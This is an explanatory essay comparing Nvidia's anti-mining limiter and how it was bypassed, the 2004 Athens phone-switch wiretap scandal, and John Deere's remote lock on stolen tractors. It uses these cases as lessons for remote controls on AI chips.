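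Nvidia launched the GeForce RTX 3060 on February 25, 2021 with software that looked for signs of Ethereum mining and cut the hash rate by about half when it found them. In the company's announcement, *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine*, Wuebbling (2021) said the aim was to get the cards to gamers. Miners could buy a separate line of Nvidia cards that did not produce graphics. In May, Nvidia extended the limiter to three more models under the label "Lite Hash Rate". Wuebbling wrote in *A Further Step to Getting GeForce Cards into the Hands of Gamers* that the extension applied only to newly made cards.

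The limiter does not seem to have affected other work. Smith (2021), in *NVIDIA To Extend Ethereum Throttle to GeForce RTX 3080*, had not seen it slow anything except Ethereum mining on the RTX 3060. Ethereum mining was easy to recognise because it depended on memory speed and fetched data almost entirely at random. AI training is harder to tell from other heavy computing, especially if the owner disguises it.

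### A mistake with a valid signature

Before the launch, an Nvidia spokesman said that a "secure handshake" between the card's chip, firmware and driver prevented anyone from removing the limiter, according to TweakTown's *NVIDIA explains 50% crypto mining hash rate drop on GeForce RTX 3060*. A driver is the software a computer uses to operate the card. Within about three weeks of the launch, Nvidia accidentally lifted much of the limit by giving developers and Windows testers a driver that lacked part of the limiter's code. Two technology sites found that their cards mined at full speed with it.

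*NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle* (Smith, 2021) explained that the cards accepted this driver because Nvidia had signed it. A signature shows who released a piece of software but not whether they meant to. Nvidia withdrew the driver, but people already had copies that would not expire. The damage was limited because large mining operations preferred Linux to Windows and some of the limiter's other checks still worked.

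Nvidia restored the limiter in a later driver, according to Laptop Mag's *Nvidia limits Ethereum mining for RTX 3060 again*. In May it began shipping revised cards with firmware that refused older drivers. But RTX 3060s already sold could keep using the faulty driver, much as H800s already in China kept their factory bandwidth limit after Washington decided it was too weak. Nvidia could have contained the mistake by giving every driver an expiry date, but every gamer's card would then have depended on regular renewals from Nvidia, like an AI chip with an operating licence.

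Miners eventually got around the limiter themselves. In May 2022 the mining company NiceHash said its software could restore full speed on some cards, according to The Block's *Crypto mining platform NiceHash says it developed workaround to Nvidia hash rate* (2022). The workaround mattered less by then. TechRadar's *Nvidia's anti-cryptomining GPUs have finally been 100% unlocked* noted that the supply and prices of graphics cards were the best they had been for many months.

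On September 15, 2022, Ethereum stopped using miners, and about a month later Nvidia removed the limiter in a new driver. A reporter for PC Gamer's *Nvidia kills mostly meaningless crypto-mining limiter on RTX 30-series GPUs* (2022) tested an RTX 3080 Ti on a similar but much smaller currency. The card's speed rose from 75 million guesses a second to more than 103 million, which was still far too slow to cover the cost of electricity. The limiter had only recognised Ethereum and a few closely related currencies, so miners had always been able to work on others at full speed.

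### What Nvidia could have done with the limiter

The limiter could not shut down a card, and nothing Nvidia announced suggests that it could single out an owner or report what anyone was doing. Smith estimated that an unrestricted RTX 3060 earned a miner about $5 a day in March 2021. At worst, then, someone could use the limiter as built to cost miners a few dollars a day per card, and only by restricting every owner of the same model.

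Nvidia also had commercial reasons for wanting the limiter. Smith pointed out that Nvidia's dedicated mining cards sold for higher prices. Miners who bought those instead of gaming cards also couldn't flood the market with used gaming cards when mining collapsed, as had happened in 2018. A sceptical customer could say that the limiter was always meant to help Nvidia's sales and that protecting gamers was an excuse.

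Nvidia had much more power through its signature on drivers and firmware. It could have released a driver that slowed a different task, such as AI training on gaming cards, to push customers towards more expensive chips. Nvidia promised not to slow cards that people already owned, according to PC Gamer's *Nvidia is 'not limiting the performance of GPUs already sold'*, but that was company policy. Owners could have refused a new driver, but they would have missed later improvements. For example, the driver that dropped the limiter also made some games much faster.

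Nvidia didn't mention the limiter's removal in that driver's release notes, according to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Removes Hashrate Limiter for RTX 30-series LHR GPUs* (2022). Nvidia could presumably have added a new limit just as quietly. But reviewers would probably have noticed, because anyone with a card and a test program can measure the card's speed.

### The phone switches in Athens

In most countries, police with a warrant can ask a phone company to tap a customer. The company's switches, the computers that connect calls, then send the police a copy of each conversation. This function can only copy calls, but the operator can use it on any customer by entering their number. In that respect it resembles general remote control of chips.

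Vodafone Greece, the country's largest mobile network, received the interception function in early 2003 as part of an ordinary software upgrade from Ericsson. The company had not bought the separate program that operators use to manage taps and check them against warrants, according to *The Athens Affair*, Prevelakis and Spinellis's reconstruction of the case from parliamentary testimony and technical documents. A Greek decree setting out procedures for lawful interception took effect only on March 10, 2005, about two years after the switches became able to copy calls.

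In early August 2004, days before the Olympic Games opened in Athens, unknown intruders took control of the function in several Vodafone switches. They used it to send copies of calls, and the callers' locations, to 14 prepaid mobile phones. Their targets included the prime minister and his wife, the ministers of defence, foreign affairs and justice, the mayor of Athens, senior military officers, journalists and peace activists. The Independent's *Vodafone fined £50m for wiretaps* put the total at 106 users.

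The intruders accidentally exposed the tapping on January 24, 2005, when they made a change that stopped some text messages from arriving. Vodafone asked Ericsson to look into the fault, and on March 4 Ericsson reported that it had found unauthorised software. Vodafone's chief executive ordered its removal on March 8 and told the government two days later. The public heard about it in February 2006, a year and a half after the tapping began.

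### What the investigators established

Greek authorities opened five investigations. Engineers worked out which numbers the intruders had tapped and recovered details of many of the calls. But nobody found any recordings, so it is unclear how many conversations the intruders heard.

Vodafone made it harder to find the culprits. It removed the software at once, which almost certainly alerted them to switch off the prepaid phones before police could trace them. It later wiped access records during an upgrade and threw out visitors' books under its routine rules. In December 2006 a Greek privacy regulator fined the company €76 million for failing to protect its network, and Vodafone said it would challenge the decision in court.

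Vodafone's network planning manager died the day after the order to remove the software. *Tsalikidis and Others v. Greece* (2017), a European Court of Human Rights judgment on the inquiry into his death, notes that nobody had established that he was involved in the tapping.

In February 2015 a Greek investigator issued an arrest warrant for a former employee of the US embassy in Athens. According to Greek Reporter's *Warrant Issued for Former US Embassy Employee on Greek Wiretapping Scandal* (2015), the investigator believed this person had bought four phones in June 2004, three of which later received tapped calls.

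The Intercept's *A Death in Athens* (2015), citing an unnamed former US intelligence official, reports that the Greek government allowed the US National Security Agency to monitor phones for terrorist threats during the Olympics, on the understanding that it would stop afterwards. In this account, the agency switched the system off, then secretly switched it back on to spy on Greek leaders. A former deputy director of the agency would neither confirm nor deny its involvement.

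If the official is right, the Greek government had invited in an ally for a limited purpose and could not reliably tell that the operation had resumed. Protecting keys from theft, an obvious concern with chip licences, would not have stopped someone who already had permission. Emergency powers over AI chips could raise the same problem, because the authority that promises to give them up might be the only one able to check that it has.

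### Two different failures

| | Mining limiter | Greek interception function |
|---|---|---|
| What it could do | Slow one kind of computation | Copy a customer's calls |
| Could it single out one person? | No | Yes, by phone number |
| How it failed | Owners got their speed back | Intruders listened to ministers |
| Time until someone noticed | Days | More than five months until the first sign, and seven until Ericsson identified the cause |
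| Who bore the cost | Gamers competing with miners for cards | The government and the phone company's own customers |

A control that its operator can use against anyone can also be used against the people who asked for it. The interception function in the Greek phone switches was meant to help the state investigate criminals, but the wrong people used it to listen to ministers' private conversations. By contrast, when Nvidia's limiter failed, its cards only did what they would have done without it.

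However, the limiter's failure was harmless partly because little depended on it. If a cap on AI training failed in the same way, a laboratory might build a dangerous model that the cap was meant to prevent. That failure could do more damage than an official abusing a working control.

Phone tapping also differs from restricting computation. A tapped phone works normally, so the owner has no reason to suspect anything, and nobody can take back a secret once an intruder has heard it. A company whose chips stopped working would notice immediately, even if it couldn't tell why, and could resume work once the chips were running again. The Greek case is therefore a better guide to the risks of chips that report on their owners than to the risks of an off-switch.

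We can't estimate how often such controls fail from two cases chosen because they went wrong. Phone companies in many countries have had interception functions for decades, and many have run them without any known capture. Prevelakis and Spinellis knew of no earlier public case in which intruders had targeted named people and may also have obtained state secrets. This is only slightly reassuring, because the Greek taps might have gone undiscovered if the intruders had not disrupted text messages.

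### A remote lock that worked

A remote lock can be useful after a theft. In 2022, Russian troops occupying the Ukrainian city of Melitopol took 27 vehicles, worth nearly $5 million, from a John Deere dealership and shipped them about 700 miles to Chechnya. The thieves could not start the combine harvesters because someone had locked them remotely, and GPS units showed that the machines were in and around Grozny, the Chechen capital, according to the German broadcaster DW.

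Much of the story comes from one Ukrainian businessman quoted by CNN. *Russians plunder $5M farm vehicles from Ukraine* (Fylyppov and Lister, CNN) reported that the thieves could not use any of the equipment, while *Russian Ag Equipment Theft Thwarted* (Reichenberger, 2022) reported only that some of it had been disabled. Vaderstad, a Swedish manufacturer whose equipment was also among that stolen from Ukrainian dealers, confirmed that its machines had been locked.

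The lock disabled the stolen harvesters and left identical machines working on other farms. A limit applied equally to every harvester could not have done this. Supporters of chip licences hope for much the same result with smuggled AI chips. The lock was only partly successful, because the thieves could still sell the machines for parts, and some experts thought hackers might get them running again.

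Locks meant to stop thieves can also restrict legitimate owners. According to DW, some people argue that someone could disable John Deere's vehicles for any reason. The company's software licence also forbids owners and independent mechanics to modify the machines, and some American farmers use pirated Ukrainian versions of the software to repair their own tractors.
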